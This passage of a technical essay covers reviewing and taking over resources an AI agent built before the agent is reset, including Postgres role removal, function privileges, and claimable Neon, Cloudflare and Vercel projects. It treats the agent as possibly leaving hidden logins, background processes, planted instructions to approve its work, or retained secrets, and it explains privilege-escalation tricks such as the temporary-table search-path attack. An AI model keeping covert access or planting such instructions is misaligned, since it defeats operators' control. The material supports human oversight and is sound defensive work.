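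The main objection to using a second model is that it may miss the same flaws as the first. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 45% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the figure stays at 45%, and the operator has paid for a second review that found nothing new. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are close to the second case because they share their architecture, training data and training rewards. It adds that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself.

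*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models share a developer or are individually accurate. Choosing a reviewer model from another developer should help, but perhaps less as models improve.

In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material, and two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. However, a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as the two Claude reviews combined, and the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. The gain may therefore have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

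An operator who can run two model reviews should use strong models from two developers and give the human request to both. Song found that withholding the original requirements barely changed the best model's score, but the planted errors were mistakes within the material. A reviewer needs the request to recognise an outgoing connection that nobody asked for.

A reviewing model reads everything in the resource, including any instructions to approve it. The model should therefore run without access to anything valuable, and a person should decide whether to accept the resource.

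### What reading can't cover

Reading a large resource in full can also take too long to be practical, however skilled the reader is. A 100 MB database like the finance team's would hold about 17 million words if it were all English text, at about 6 bytes per word including the space after it. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take about 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. The reader would be looking at rows of figures for far longer than Anthropic's testers had been looking at prompts.

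Reading the whole database at $50 an hour would cost about $55,000. The finance team allowed $1,000 for the review, which would pay for 20 hours, enough to read 300,000 words, or 1.8% of the contents. Real databases hold numbers and indexes as well as text, so the figures will differ, but not by enough to make a full reading practical.

A model could read the text much faster than a human reader, but it would still miss some of what a person would want to know, and it would read any instructions hidden in the text. Reducing the amount of text to review is usually better.

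### Rebuild, compare, export or sample

The best way to review a deployment or a scheduled job is to rebuild it. The reviewer reads the source code and settings, saves the approved version where the agent can't change it, and has a clean machine build a new copy from that version. The team then switches its users to the new copy and shuts down the old one. This removes anything the agent changed by hand on the old machine, such as an extra login or a background process.

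Once a reviewer has read a resource's source code, rebuilding the resource from that code often takes little extra work. Accepting the running version avoids a move, but the reviewer still has to read the code and must also establish that the running program came from it. Rebuilding is harder when the resource works only because of an undocumented adjustment, which the team will discover when the new copy fails. Running both copies side by side for a few days, with only one able to write data, makes such failures much less disruptive.

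Rebuilding doesn't fix flaws in the source code or show that the outside packages the code depends on are safe. These packages are often far larger than the code, and nobody on the team will read them. The reviewer can pin their exact versions, remove any that the program doesn't use, and check the rest against public lists of known flaws.

If the source code is missing or too tangled to follow, someone should rewrite the resource from the human request. Rewriting part of a resource is also a useful test. Rahman and colleagues' respondents were more likely to reimplement some of the logic themselves when checking a non-trivial change made by an AI than one made by a person. For a financial report, a colleague could calculate three months' totals in a spreadsheet and compare them with the job's output.

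An operator can also build the program from the reviewed source on a clean machine and compare the fingerprint, or hash, of that copy with the running version's. If the fingerprints match, the review of the source also covers the running program. A mismatch may be harmless, because many build tools insert the build time or arrange files differently each time. The operator already has a clean copy to deploy by this point, so the comparison is mainly useful for working out what happened. If the running version differed meaningfully, the team may need to check what it did to the data while it was running.

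A database needs a different approach because its value is in its contents. The reviewer writes or approves a fixed schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the kind of value each column may hold, and creates an empty database from it. The operator then exports only the rows, as plain data, and loads them into the new database, which rejects anything that doesn't fit the schema. For example, a date column accepts only dates, and an account code must appear in the official list of accounts. The operator does not copy the old triggers, functions or user accounts.

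Free text is the difficulty because it can contain instructions. If 2% of the 100 MB is free text, a person would need about 22 hours to read it, compared with 1,100 hours for everything. The team can often drop a free-text column or replace it with a short list of permitted values. If the column has to stay, the team should keep it out of all prompts until someone has reviewed it. A fixed schema also doesn't ensure that figures are correct, so the accountants should compare the totals with bank statements or another source that the agent never touched.

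Sampling helps find widespread errors. If 1% of the rows are wrong, a random sample of 300 rows will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if there is a single planted row among a million, the same sample has a 0.03% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to judge whether the agent copied figures carefully, but a very poor way to look for a hidden instruction.

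### Is a weak gate worth having?

Every kind of review described here misses a substantial share of problems, but fewer get through than with no review. Shen and colleagues calculated the effect for agent-written fixes of which one in six is wrong, the share they counted for Django. Having Claude Opus 5.5 review the fixes at high effort raises the share of accepted fixes that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%. This cuts the share that are wrong by almost half and costs about 12 cents a review.

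The share of accepted fixes that are correct depends on how many were correct before they reached the gate. If half the fixes were wrong, only 67.5% of those accepted would be correct. An operator resetting an agent because it has been behaving strangely may be closer to that situation, and should then lean towards rebuilding from the human request.

Whether a human review is worth its cost depends on how much damage the resource could do. Suppose a reviewer would catch half of all hidden problems. For the finance team's dashboard, with its assumed 1% chance of causing $50,000 of harm, a review would prevent $250 of expected harm, which is less than the $800 it costs. If the possible harm were $500,000, the review would prevent $2,500. It therefore makes sense to list the connections and secrets of every resource, which the handover requires anyway, but to read closely only the resources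 that could do serious damage.

The reviewer can also use the lists to find permissions to reduce. For example, a dashboard that only displays figures can use a read-only database account. Reducing permissions limits the harm even from flaws the reviewer misses.

A weak review can be worse than no review because people treat whatever has passed it as safe. Once a named colleague has approved a resource that an agent built, the next person to connect it to something may not check it again. In the example above, the review reduces the chance of a hidden problem from 1% to 0.5%. If the approval then leads the team to give the resource enough extra access to double the possible harm, the expected harm is the same as it was without the review. If the possible harm triples, the team would have been better off without the review.

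If the approval is a single ticked box, nobody can later tell a two-day review from a two-minute one. The reviewer should record which version was reviewed, who or what examined it, what evidence they used and which parts nobody read. For a finance team's database, the reviewer might record that a person read the schema and all the triggers, that the totals matched the bank statements, and that nobody read the free-text column, which no model may use. The approval should lapse when the resource changes or gains new access. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse the resource, because otherwise the team will accept it whatever the reviewer finds.

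## Transferring ownership and replacing the agent's identity

After a resource passes review, the operator transfers it to its new owner. Most platforms have a command or menu item for this, and some hosting services use a claim link, a time-limited URL that lets a person take ownership of something an agent created. A transfer usually changes which account can edit, share or delete the resource. Even after a transfer, the resource may still run with the agent's permissions and contain secrets the agent knows, and other accounts may keep access the agent gave them.

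Suppose the operator makes the head of finance the owner of the nightly report and does nothing else. The scheduler now displays the head of finance's name, but the report still logs in to the database as the agent, uses the model key the agent created, and accepts edits from a second account the agent invited. If the report sends out wrong figures, the head of finance will have to explain them, even though the agent could have changed the report the night before.

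Alteryx's *Transfer Asset Ownership*, a help page for a data-analysis platform, explains that the original owner keeps access to a transferred asset as a collaborator, unless it is a macro, because users can't share macros. The transfer doesn't change the permissions a person needs to use the asset, so a new owner without permission for an imported dataset still can't use it. When a data connection is transferred, the new owner may have to enter login details again.

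Keeping the former owner as a collaborator is a mistake when that owner is an agent the operator is about to reset, though it is convenient when a colleague changes teams and may need to answer questions about old work. Alteryx calls the transfer an important step before an administrator disables or removes a user. For an agent, the removal has to follow, because the transfer alone leaves it able to open most of what it gave up. The permission rule can also cause trouble. If the new owner's first attempt to run a workflow fails, someone in a hurry may restore the old login details, which puts the agent's secret back into a resource that now belongs to a person.

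### Taking over a Postgres database

The cleanest way to take over an agent's database is to load its reviewed rows into a new one, but that isn't always practical, for example if a dozen other programs connect to the old database. Moving the rows to a new database on the same server also leaves the agent's account in place, because Postgres accounts, called roles, belong to the whole server and not to one database. The operator therefore has to deal with the agent's role in either case.

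A role can own objects, such as tables and functions, and it can hold privileges on objects that belong to other roles. Postgres won't delete a role that still has either. PostgreSQL's *Dropping Roles* (PostgreSQL is the program's full name) gives a recipe of three commands. If the agent's role is report_agent and the new owner is finance_data, the operator runs:

```
-- in every database on the server
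REASSIGN OWNED BY report_agent TO finance_data;
DROP OWNED BY report_agent;

-- once, at the end
DROP ROLE report_agent;
```

REASSIGN OWNED transfers every object the agent's role owns in the current database to finance_data. The person who runs it needs to be a member of both roles. According to PostgreSQL's *REASSIGN OWNED*, the command doesn't change the agent's privileges on other people's tables or any default privileges, which are rules that grant access to objects as people create them. If a default privilege lets the agent read each new table the accountants create, it will still apply after the change of owner.

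DROP OWNED removes those leftovers. It revokes the role's privileges in the current database and on objects that all databases share, as PostgreSQL's *DROP OWNED* (2026) explains. It also deletes everything the role still owns there, so an operator who ran it on the finance team's database before transferring ownership would delete the figures that exist nowhere else.

For an agent's work, transferring approved tables one at a time is better than the more convenient bulk transfer. Suppose the agent left 14 tables and the team approved nine. REASSIGN OWNED would give the team all 14. The operator can instead move the nine approved tables individually, with commands such as ALTER TABLE ledger OWNER TO finance_data, and then delete the rest with DROP OWNED. Anything the operator overlooks is then deleted instead of being transferred to the team unnoticed, so the operator should keep a tested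 backup in case it was important.

Both OWNED commands work only in the database the operator is connected to. Laurenz Albe of the Postgres consultancy CYBERTEC explains in *How to DROP ROLE or DROP USER in PostgreSQL* (2022) that no single command can delete a role with everything that depends on it, because a role can own things in several databases and an SQL command reaches only one.

An operator can easily stop too early, because databases are shared objects and a single REASSIGN OWNED transfers all the databases the agent owns. Suppose the agent created both databases on a server, finance and staging. Running REASSIGN OWNED in finance makes finance_data the owner of both. A list of databases no longer shows the agent's name, but the agent still owns every table in staging. If the operator then connects to staging and runs only DROP OWNED, Postgres deletes those tables.

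DROP OWNED fails if someone else's object depends on one of the agent's, for example when an accountant has built a saved query on one of the five unwanted tables. Adding CASCADE forces the deletion but can also delete other users' objects. The operator should treat the failure as evidence that somebody uses the table, and ask them about it. The operator can rehearse both OWNED commands by running them in a transaction and rolling it back, preferably at a quiet hour because the commands lock the tables.

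DROP ROLE is a useful check on the rest of the work because it fails if any object on the server still depends on the role. Its messages identify what the operator still has to reassign or drop. But it checks only the role that the operator names. If the agent created a second login for a test script, or learned the password of an accountant's account, DROP ROLE will still succeed. The operator should list every role on the server, match each one to a person or a program, and change the password of any account the agent could have used.

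The recipe doesn't work if the agent used the server's first superuser, an account with unlimited rights that Postgres creates at installation and usually names postgres. Albe notes that nobody can drop this role and that neither of the OWNED commands accepts it. An agent that set up its own database server may well have used it, because no other account exists at the start. The operator can change the password and move the objects by hand. A harder problem is that the agent may have written functions in what Postgres calls untrusted languages, which only superusers can do. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* warns that such functions can get around any access control. The operator should therefore copy the rows to a new server, even if a dozen programs need new settings.

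Albe recommends that the new owner be a group role instead of a person's own role. The finance team would create a finance_data role without a login or a password, make it the owner of the tables, and add two colleagues as members. When one of them leaves, an administrator can drop that person's role without reassigning anything.

### Functions that gain permissions when the owner changes

A function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's permissions, so transferring it can make it more dangerous. PostgreSQL's *ALTER FUNCTION* states that after a change of owner the function "will subsequently execute as the new owner".

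Suppose the agent wrote a function that returns all the rows of any table the caller names. The agent could read nine finance tables, so the function could return only those nine. To finish the clean-up quickly, an administrator reassigns everything to a superuser account, and the function can now also return the payroll table. By default any account may call a new function, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION*, so the read-only account behind the dashboard can now read everyone's salary. A reviewer who compares the function's code before and after the transfer will find no difference.

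Postgres normally prevents an agent from making an administrator the owner of its function, because users can give a function only to a role they belong to. Superusers are exempt from this rule, so an administrator who is a superuser can make the transfer by accident.

The simplest protection is to choose a new owner with few permissions, such as finance_data. The operator can also change the functions before the transfer. Tenable's security audit check *Ensure excessive function privileges are revoked* advises switching them to SECURITY INVOKER where possible, so that each runs with its caller's permissions. If a function needs its owner's permissions, the operator revokes the general right to call it and grants that right only to the accounts that need it.

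Such functions also need a fixed search path, the list of places where Postgres looks for a table when a command gives only its name. By default, Postgres searches a user's temporary tables first. The PostgreSQL documentation gives the example of a function that checks a password against a table called pwds. A caller can create a temporary table with the same name, fill it with passwords of their choosing, and have the function approve one of them. Setting the path to trusted places, with temporary tables last, prevents this.

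SECURITY INVOKER is also dangerous, because the agent's code then runs with the permissions of a person who may not know it exists. If an administrator corrects one figure in a table that the agent built, the table's triggers usually run with the administrator's rights. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Surprising Behavior Roles Privileges* describes the general problem that users don't control what code runs with their privileges. A superuser can safely rebuild an index on an untrusted user's table, because Postgres handles such maintenance commands specially, but the wiki calls an ordinary read or insert on the same table highly dangerous.

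PostgreSQL's standard advice is to write queries that refer only to objects with trusted owners. This is not enough after a handover, because every table then has a trusted owner but keeps the triggers, functions and access rules the agent wrote. Anyone who checks the owner column before running a query will conclude that the table is safe. The reviewer therefore has to read or delete that code before the operator changes the owner.

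### New owner, new identity and new secrets for the nightly report

The team has already rewritten the nightly report's prompt and now needs to replace the agent's credentials and run-as identity, which the report runs with, with new ones that the agent never held. The table gives one way to do this.

| | Under the agent | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the report | The agent's account | A finance group with two members |
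| Run-as identity | The agent's account, which can edit every finance table | A new account that can read the two tables the report uses |
| Secrets | A database password, a model key and an email key, all known to the agent | Three new ones that a team member creates |
| Other access | A second account that the agent invited | None |

A team member should create each new secret at the service that issues it and paste it into the scheduler's secret store. If the agent did this, it would have a copy. Once the report has run successfully with the new secrets, the team should revoke the old ones at the services that issued them. Deleting them from the code isn't enough, because the version history may still contain them and moves to the new owner with the project.

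A single transfer command does more of this on some platforms than on others. On Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing data, changing the owner of a scheduled job, called a task, also changes the permissions it runs with. Snowflake's *Introduction to tasks* explains that a system service normally runs each task with the privileges of the role that owns it. The service has no login details and no person can act under its identity, so a task run this way has no database password to steal or replace, although it may still hold a model key.

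According to Snowflake's *GRANT OWNERSHIP*, the transfer command fails if other roles already have access to the object, unless the operator chooses to revoke or copy that access. If the agent gave access to the accountants, an auditor and a role for its own test script, revoking removes all three grants, and the new owner has to restore the first two by hand. Copying keeps all three but lists the new owner as having granted them, so the listing no longer shows that the agent gave its own script access.

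Copying grants also changes how later revocations work. If the auditor had passed the access on to a contractor, revoking the auditor's access with the CASCADE option would normally remove the contractor's too. After a transfer with copied grants, someone has to revoke the contractor's access separately. Snowflake offers the revoke option to protect new owners from inheriting access they don't know about, and its documentation recommends revoking first and granting again afterwards. The operator should always do this for an agent's resources, even though the accountants lose access for a few minutes.

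The operator must suspend a scheduled task before transferring it. Suspending cancels future runs, but a run that has already started continues with the old version of the code. The transfer covers only objects that exist at the time. Snowflake lets an administrator set a rule that assigns future tables to a particular role, so the operator should search for any rule that names the agent's role. Otherwise the agent's role could own a table that an accountant creates next month.

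If an administrator deletes the agent's role without first transferring its tasks, Snowflake pauses the tasks and gives them to the role that carried out the deletion. The pause gives the team time to notice the change. But if the administrator used ACCOUNTADMIN, the most powerful role on a Snowflake account, and someone resumes a task without changing its owner because the accountants are asking for their report, the agent's code will run with ACCOUNTADMIN's rights. Tenable's *Ensure that Snowflake tasks are not owned by the ACCOUNTADMIN or SECURITYADMIN* advises giving each task to a custom role that has only the privileges the task needs.

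A Snowflake task can also run as a specific user, which is set separately from the task's owner. Snowflake's *Monitor task runs* shows where to find both, in the OWNER and EXECUTE_AS_USER columns. If EXECUTE_AS_USER contains the agent's user, the new owner role needs the IMPERSONATE privilege on that user before the task can run. Granting the privilege would quickly get the report working again, but it would keep the agent's identity in use, so the team should instead change which user the task runs as.

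GitHub, which hosts code and can run programs on a schedule, links each scheduled workflow to a user account that it calls the actor. It has no single owner column for these workflows. According to GitHub, removing the actor from an organisation doesn't stop the workflow, and later runs still appear under that user. The scheduled runs do stop if someone suspends or deletes the user's account.

The workflow's actor matters when the agent has its own GitHub account. An administrator who removes the account from the company's organisation may think the agent is gone while its report still runs every night under its name. Suspending the account stops the report. The team can avoid both outcomes by changing the actor first. If someone has deactivated the workflow, a person with write access can restart it and become its actor by changing the schedule, for example from 2:15 to 2:20. Editing any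 other line of the file doesn't have this effect.

Deactivating a workflow is weak protection against an agent that still has write access, because the agent could reactivate it by changing the schedule. A person can unintentionally become the actor for a repository's scheduled workflows by changing its default branch (the main version of the code), and may find months later that a finance report is running under their name. Notifications about failed runs go to the user who created the workflow or last changed its schedule, so they may go to the agent's mailbox until the team changes the schedule.

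Workflows in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks, are called flows, and they reach other services through stored connections that depend on somebody's login. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* explains how administrators can give an abandoned flow a new co-owner, and warns that the flow can fail if its connections belong to the departed user's account. Assigning a co-owner doesn't by itself replace that login. Microsoft's separate instructions for removing an owner advise updating the credentials for any connections that used that person's account.

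### Reassigning an agent together with its transcripts

Sometimes a team wants to keep an existing agent and change only who is responsible for it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an administrator can reassign an agent whose owner has left or changed jobs. Microsoft describes a more complete transfer than Alteryx's, in which the old owner loses access and the new owner gets permission to build in the environment where the agent runs. The new owner must belong to the same organisation, and the command doesn't work on older bots, which Microsoft calls classic chatbots.

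The transfer can also expose old conversations, because a new owner with the Read transcript privilege can read all of the agent's existing transcripts. For example, an employee may have asked the agent about sick leave or a dispute with their manager while someone in human resources owned it. If that manager becomes the new owner and has the privilege, they could read those questions.

Microsoft's rule treats the transcripts as part of the agent. This is useful because a new owner needs the conversation to find out why the agent gave a wrong answer, though most new owners don't need every conversation since the agent was built. Before reassigning the agent, an administrator can check whether the new owner has the privilege and withhold it until the team has decided which transcripts to keep. The same question arises on other platforms whenever a resource stores its own history, such as a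 report that keeps a copy of every email it has sent.

### A person's own account or a service identity

The nightly report needs an account to run under. The team can realistically use either the new owner's own account or a service identity, which is an account for software with a named person responsible for it. A personal account is quicker to set up and makes clear who is responsible for the report.

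*When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break* (Dodds, 2026) makes the best case for personal accounts, though Dodds has an interest in the answer because he writes for Kody, a product that works this way. In Kody, the team owns a workflow's code, but each scheduled job runs as the person who switched it on. When that person leaves the organisation, the job pauses until a colleague reviews it and switches it on under their own name. Kody never falls back on somebody else's access. Dodds contrasts this with a flaky-test report that keeps arriving after its author has left, because it runs on the author's old machine with the author's GitHub token.

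A person's account can usually do far more than a report needs. If the head of finance can approve payments, a report that runs as the head of finance can too. That increases the harm the report could do, perhaps enough that it isn't worth keeping. Snowflake warns that a task running as a person gains all of that person's privileges, including any granted after the task is set up, so if the head of finance takes over payroll next year, the report gains access to payroll as well.

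Personal accounts can also make the logs misleading. In an example from Snowflake, Jane gives Billy a role that can act on her behalf, and Billy changes a scheduled task so that it runs as her. The history records that Billy made the change, but every later run appears under Jane's name. If an agent's old report ran as the head of finance, the log would show them reading thousands of rows at two o'clock every morning. An investigator would have to work out which entries came from the person and which from the program, and an intruder in the account would be harder to notice.

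For production work, Snowflake recommends a separate service user for each team or business process. In July 2026 Microsoft similarly recommended giving each agent a dedicated identity with a named owner, a written purpose and only the permissions its tasks need. It also warned that when several agents share a secret, nobody can tell which one acted, and revoking access becomes slow and incomplete. The same applies to the programs an agent leaves behind. If the dashboard and the report log in with the same password, the team can't shut out one without breaking the other.

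Service identities only partly solve the logging problem. In Snowflake's example of its recommended setup, any team member can change the task, and the log records the service user as the one who changed it, so it correctly shows what the program did but not which person altered it. The team can fill this gap by keeping the task's code in version control, which records who made each change. Microsoft wants logs to record the identity, the role it used, the resource, the action, the time and, if there was one, the user on whose behalf the program acted.

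Staff turnover affects both choices. Suppose that 15% of employees leave each year and that ten reports each depend on a different person. The chance that at least one of them leaves in a year is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If the reports run under personal accounts, the team will probably lose at least one that year. If they run under service identities, all ten will continue, but at least one will probably have nobody responsible for it, and nobody is likely to notice because the figures still arrive every morning.

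Dodds would prefer the broken report, because somebody has to deal with it. He is probably right for a small internal summary. But if the company needs a report to pay its suppliers, readers shouldn't find out that it depended on a colleague only after that colleague has left.

A team can get most of the benefit of both by giving the service identity an expiry date. In Postgres, the team can set a role's password to expire after, for example, six months. A month before then, the named owner receives a reminder, confirms that people still use the report, and renews the password. Someone in charge of service identities should also receive the reminder, so that they can find a new owner before the password expires if the current one has left. If they can't find one, a sensible last resort is to follow NIST's rule of disabling accounts that no longer belong to any individual.

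For the finance team, the report and the dashboard should each have a service identity, because several people rely on them and neither needs more than read access to a few tables. Setting up the two accounts might take an administrator an hour. A spreadsheet tool that one accountant asked the agent to build, and that nobody else uses, can run under that accountant's own account and reasonably stop working when the accountant leaves. The named owner should be one person, with a deputy for holidays, rather than a shared mailbox, so that someone can explain why the report has a particular permission.

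## Hosting services that delete an agent's work unless a person claims it

An agent's resource normally stays in place until somebody deletes it. Some hosting companies, however, let agents without an account create a temporary database or website, then delete it unless a person claims it in time. The agent gives the person a claim link, and the resource becomes permanent once claimed.

The companies mainly wanted to get agents past the sign-up page. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that a login page or a multi-factor authentication prompt annoys a developer at a keyboard but completely stops a background agent. Deleting unclaimed work at a deadline keeps it from piling up on the host's servers and does part of an operator's clean-up.

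### How Claimable Neon works

Neon hosts Postgres databases. Its Claimable Neon service, launched in September 2026, is a useful example because Neon documents what happens to each of the agent's credentials.

The agent starts by reading auth.md, a file of instructions that Neon publishes for agents. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, designed the format, which allows three kinds of registration. An agent's provider can vouch for a signed-in user, a person can confirm a code while the agent waits, or the agent can register anonymously, which is the kind Neon uses. Landgraf and Proser (2026) write in *Claimable Neon* that Neon could have admitted only a list of known agents, but wanted to see which agents would find the instructions and which projects people would keep.

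Neon then creates one project, which contains the database, and gives the agent an identity assertion, a signed secret that the agent exchanges for access tokens. Each token lasts 15 minutes and works only on that project. The agent also gets the database's address and password, but never the project's API key, which Neon keeps. Neon caps the project at 100 MB of storage, so the finance team's database would only just fit.

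An unclaimed project expires 72 hours after the agent creates it. The agent requests a claim code when the person is ready, and the code expires after 15 minutes. The agent can request another code while the project still exists, and each new code cancels the previous unused one. A person who returns within the 72 hours can therefore still claim the project, but a link in an old chat message will no longer work.

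Neon withholds some services until a person claims the project. These services include Functions, which runs code, and AI Gateway, which connects programs to language models. An agent that requests one gets a refusal marked "requires_claim". Neon tells agents to report the refusal and offer a claim link rather than silently drop the feature.

The claim itself has four steps:

1. The person opens the link. Nothing changes yet, and the agent can still read and write the data.
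2. The person signs in and continues to Neon. Neon revokes the project key, the agent's access tokens and the database password, and only then shows the page for accepting the transfer. The person has a new 15-minute window to accept.
3. The person chooses an organisation and accepts. The claim's status changes from "pending" to "accepted" once the project has moved.
4. Neon revokes the identity assertion, and the status becomes "reconciled".

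Between steps 2 and 4, the agent can still exchange its identity assertion for a token, but the token gives no access to the project. The agent can use it only to check the claim's status or, if the window has expired, to request a replacement code.

Because the revocation comes first, a person never owns the database while the agent still has a working password from Neon. But the revocation also cuts off every other program using that password. A dashboard that uses it to read from the database, for example, stops working at step 2 and stays down until someone gives it the new password. If the window expires before the claimant finishes, Neon doesn't restore the old password, so the dashboard stays down until someone completes a claim.

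Neon also publishes steps for the agent to follow after the claim. The person signs in to Neon from the command line, and the agent then runs two commands that fetch the new database address and password. This suits a developer who wants to continue with the same agent, but during a reset it would give the old agent back the access that the claim had just removed, so nobody should sign in to Neon on that agent's machine. Neon's list of revoked credentials also doesn't include extra logins that the agent created inside Postgres, so the new owner still has to check the database's roles.

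### The same company's other transfer interface

Neon's *Claimable database integration guide* describes a separate interface, still in private preview, for companies that create databases for their customers. The company creates the project in its own Neon account, requests a transfer and sends the customer a claim link. The link lasts 24 hours by default, and the guide's example sets it to a week. Anyone with the link can claim the project, but only once, so if the wrong person claims it first, the customer sees an error.

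The important difference is that with this interface, the connection string, which contains the database's address, username and password, stays valid after the transfer. The guide says companies should have their customers change the password immediately after claiming. It also says the company loses all access to the project once the transfer is complete, but that can only be true of managing the project through Neon, because anyone who kept the connection string can still read and alter the data until the customer changes the password.

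This is a sensible choice for the intended users, because the customer's application keeps running through the transfer and the former owner is a business with a reputation to protect. It is a poor choice when the former owner is an agent facing a reset.

Both of Neon's interfaces transfer the project to a new owner, but only Claimable Neon also replaces the credentials, which ends the agent's access to the data. The new owner can check which kind of transfer took place by trying the old connection string, which should fail if the credentials were replaced.

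Cloudinary, which stores images and video for websites, keeps the API key and secret the same after a claim so that whatever the agent built keeps working, according to its *Claimable Cloud API reference*. Zinc, whose service lets software place orders, also leaves the agent's test key working after a claim, but doesn't give the agent a key that can spend money.

A claim can increase an agent's access. In WorkOS's general auth.md design, the claim upgrades an anonymous agent's permissions in place. In WorkOS's example, an agent that could only read public data can also write data after the claim. Neon follows the same protocol, but its claim ends the agent's access to the project. The operator therefore has to check whether a claim on a particular service takes the work away from the agent or approves the agent to continue.

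### Cloudflare and Vercel

Cloudflare, which hosts websites and small programs called Workers, announced temporary accounts for AI agents on 19 June in *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026). When an agent with no login runs the usual deployment command, the tool prints an instruction to try again with the option `--temporary`. If the agent does so, Cloudflare creates a temporary account, which can hold a database and message queues as well as the program.

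Cloudflare's temporary account lasts 60 minutes. According to *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, the person has to finish the claim within that time, not just open the link. Anyone who has the link can take ownership.

Cloudflare gives the agent, or the platform it works for, an API token for the temporary account. According to the documentation, claiming the account doesn't give the platform permanent access, and later deployments need a separate login. The documentation doesn't mention the claim revoking the token. Cloudflare called the token "short-lived" in the June version of the page, and in the current version it tells platforms to delete their copies by the expiry time. The token probably stops working within the hour, but an agent might still be able to change the program after the claim and before then. The new owner can look for the token in the account's settings and revoke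 it, but should still wait until the hour is over before adding anything valuable to the account.

Vercel, which also hosts websites, has two versions of this. In the first, which resembles Cloudflare's, an agent without a login can run Vercel's deployment command with `--temporary` and get a site that expires unless someone claims it. The command prints how long the person has to claim it.

The second is for agents and platforms that already have a Vercel account. According to Vercel's *Claim Deployments*, the agent requests a transfer code, valid for 24 hours, and puts it in a link. Anyone with the link can claim the project. Only the code has a deadline, so this version is not really claim-or-expire. Vercel describes no deletion when the code expires, so an unclaimed project presumably stays in the agent's account indefinitely.

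When a person claims a website, its databases can move with it. Vercel's *Claimed deployments now include third-party resources* announced this with the database company Prisma as the first provider, and Neon and Supabase now support it too. Vercel's *Accept Resources Transfer Request* specifies that a transferred database stays connected to the project.

Vercel doesn't state what happens to the agent's token. The token belongs to an account that no longer owns the project, so the agent should lose control of the project's settings. Its knowledge of the project's secrets is a bigger concern. Vercel's *Transferring a project* lists what moves in an ordinary transfer between teams, including environment variables (and any secrets in them), scheduled jobs and the link to the project's code repository. A claim probably moves the same things. If the agent can still change the code in that repository,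 it may be able to change the website without any access to Vercel.

Vercel's *Native Integration Flows* requires a database company to change the owner, link the database to the new account and cancel the claim ID when someone accepts a claim, but it doesn't list replacing the password. If the new owner later replaces the password through the database company, Vercel updates the project's environment variables, but the running website keeps the old password until someone redeploys it. The website will probably be broken until then.

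| | Time limit | If nobody claims | Agent's credentials after a claim | Left for the new owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimable Neon | 72 hours for the project, 15 minutes for each code | The project expires | Neon revokes them all, the identity assertion last | Give other programs the new password |
| Neon's transfer interface | 24 hours by default, for the link only | The project stays with the company that created it | The connection string still works | Change the password |
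| Cloudflare temporary account | 60 minutes | Cloudflare deletes the account and its contents | Cloudflare doesn't state when the token stops working | Revoke the token or wait out the hour |
| Vercel transfer code | 24 hours, for the code only | The project presumably stays in the agent's account | Vercel doesn't state this, and the secrets probably move unchanged | Replace the secrets and redeploy |

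### What a claim leaves undone

None of the four services requires people to look at what they are claiming. Simon Willison, a programmer who tried Cloudflare's version, published a picture of the claim page. A red banner counts down the time left, above the program's name and a button for claiming the account "and all its resources". Vercel's ordinary transfer page lists the domains and environment variables that will move, which a reviewer needs, but its instructions for claiming a temporary deployment mention no such list. People who approve almost every permission prompt from a coding agent will probably approve most claims too.

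A countdown also encourages people to claim work before deciding whether they want it, or can make them lose work they did want. Cloudflare designed its accounts for background agents that work without a human present, yet a human has to claim the work within an hour, even if the agent deploys it at two in the morning. Losing a database is worse than losing a page, because the agent can deploy the page's code again to a new temporary account, but nobody can redeploy the rows that people entered in the database.

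Neon's 72-hour deadline covers an ordinary weekend but not a four-day holiday. The payment company Stripe gives people seven days to claim a test account that an agent created from the command line, and its *Claimable Sandboxes v2* allows 60 days if a platform created the account. People can miss even a long deadline. In a forum thread, *Stripe sandbox claim token expired*, a Replit user reports that they couldn't publish an app because the claim link for its Stripe test account had expired, although the app's code didn't use that connection.

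Claimants can avoid most of the rush by claiming a project before the deadline and reviewing it afterwards. Neon and Vercel let the claimant choose which organisation or team receives the project, so a company can keep an otherwise empty one for this purpose. A colleague can then review the project there before anyone connects it to other systems. Naming the destination in advance also prevents a well-meaning employee from claiming, for example, a finance database into a free personal account that the company doesn't control.

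Unclaimed work is also easy to lose during the reset. A temporary project belongs to no company account, so it won't appear in the company's list of cloud resources, and a file on the agent's machine may be the only way to reach it. Cloudflare's tool stores the temporary account's details in a settings folder, and Cloudinary's writes the claim link to the project's .env file. Neon's keeps the identity assertion in its credential store, and nobody can request a new claim code without that assertion. The operator should therefore search the machine for unclaimed projects before wiping it. Neon's `neon claim list` command helps with this.

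The largest gap in the claim process is that most agents with company access never enter it. Landgraf and Proser advise an agent that can already use a Neon account to do so. Cloudflare's --temporary option returns an error if the agent has a Cloudflare login, and Cloudflare recommends permanent accounts for production work. An agent that has worked for a finance team for weeks will usually have a login, and a company's own Postgres server or scheduler normally keeps whatever a valid account creates until somebody deletes it.

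If an agent creates a Neon project without a login, someone would have to claim it within three days, long before the work is finished. The project then becomes an ordinary one in the team's account, and the agent needs new credentials from the team to continue. The claim process doesn't cover what the agent adds after that, so at the reset the operator has to withdraw those credentials and deal with the later work. InfoQ's article *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* quotes a similar concern from Ronald Simons, the founder of Treenia, that temporary credentials solve the deployment problem but leave open who will own and answer for what agents build over time.

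### Copying the pattern with expiry dates

An operator can get much of the same effect inside a company by putting an expiry date on everything an agent creates. The agent works in its own area, such as a separate cloud project or section of the database. A register lists each resource, its expiry date and the person who asked for it. Every night, a cleaning job checks the agent's area against the register and stops anything expired or unlisted.

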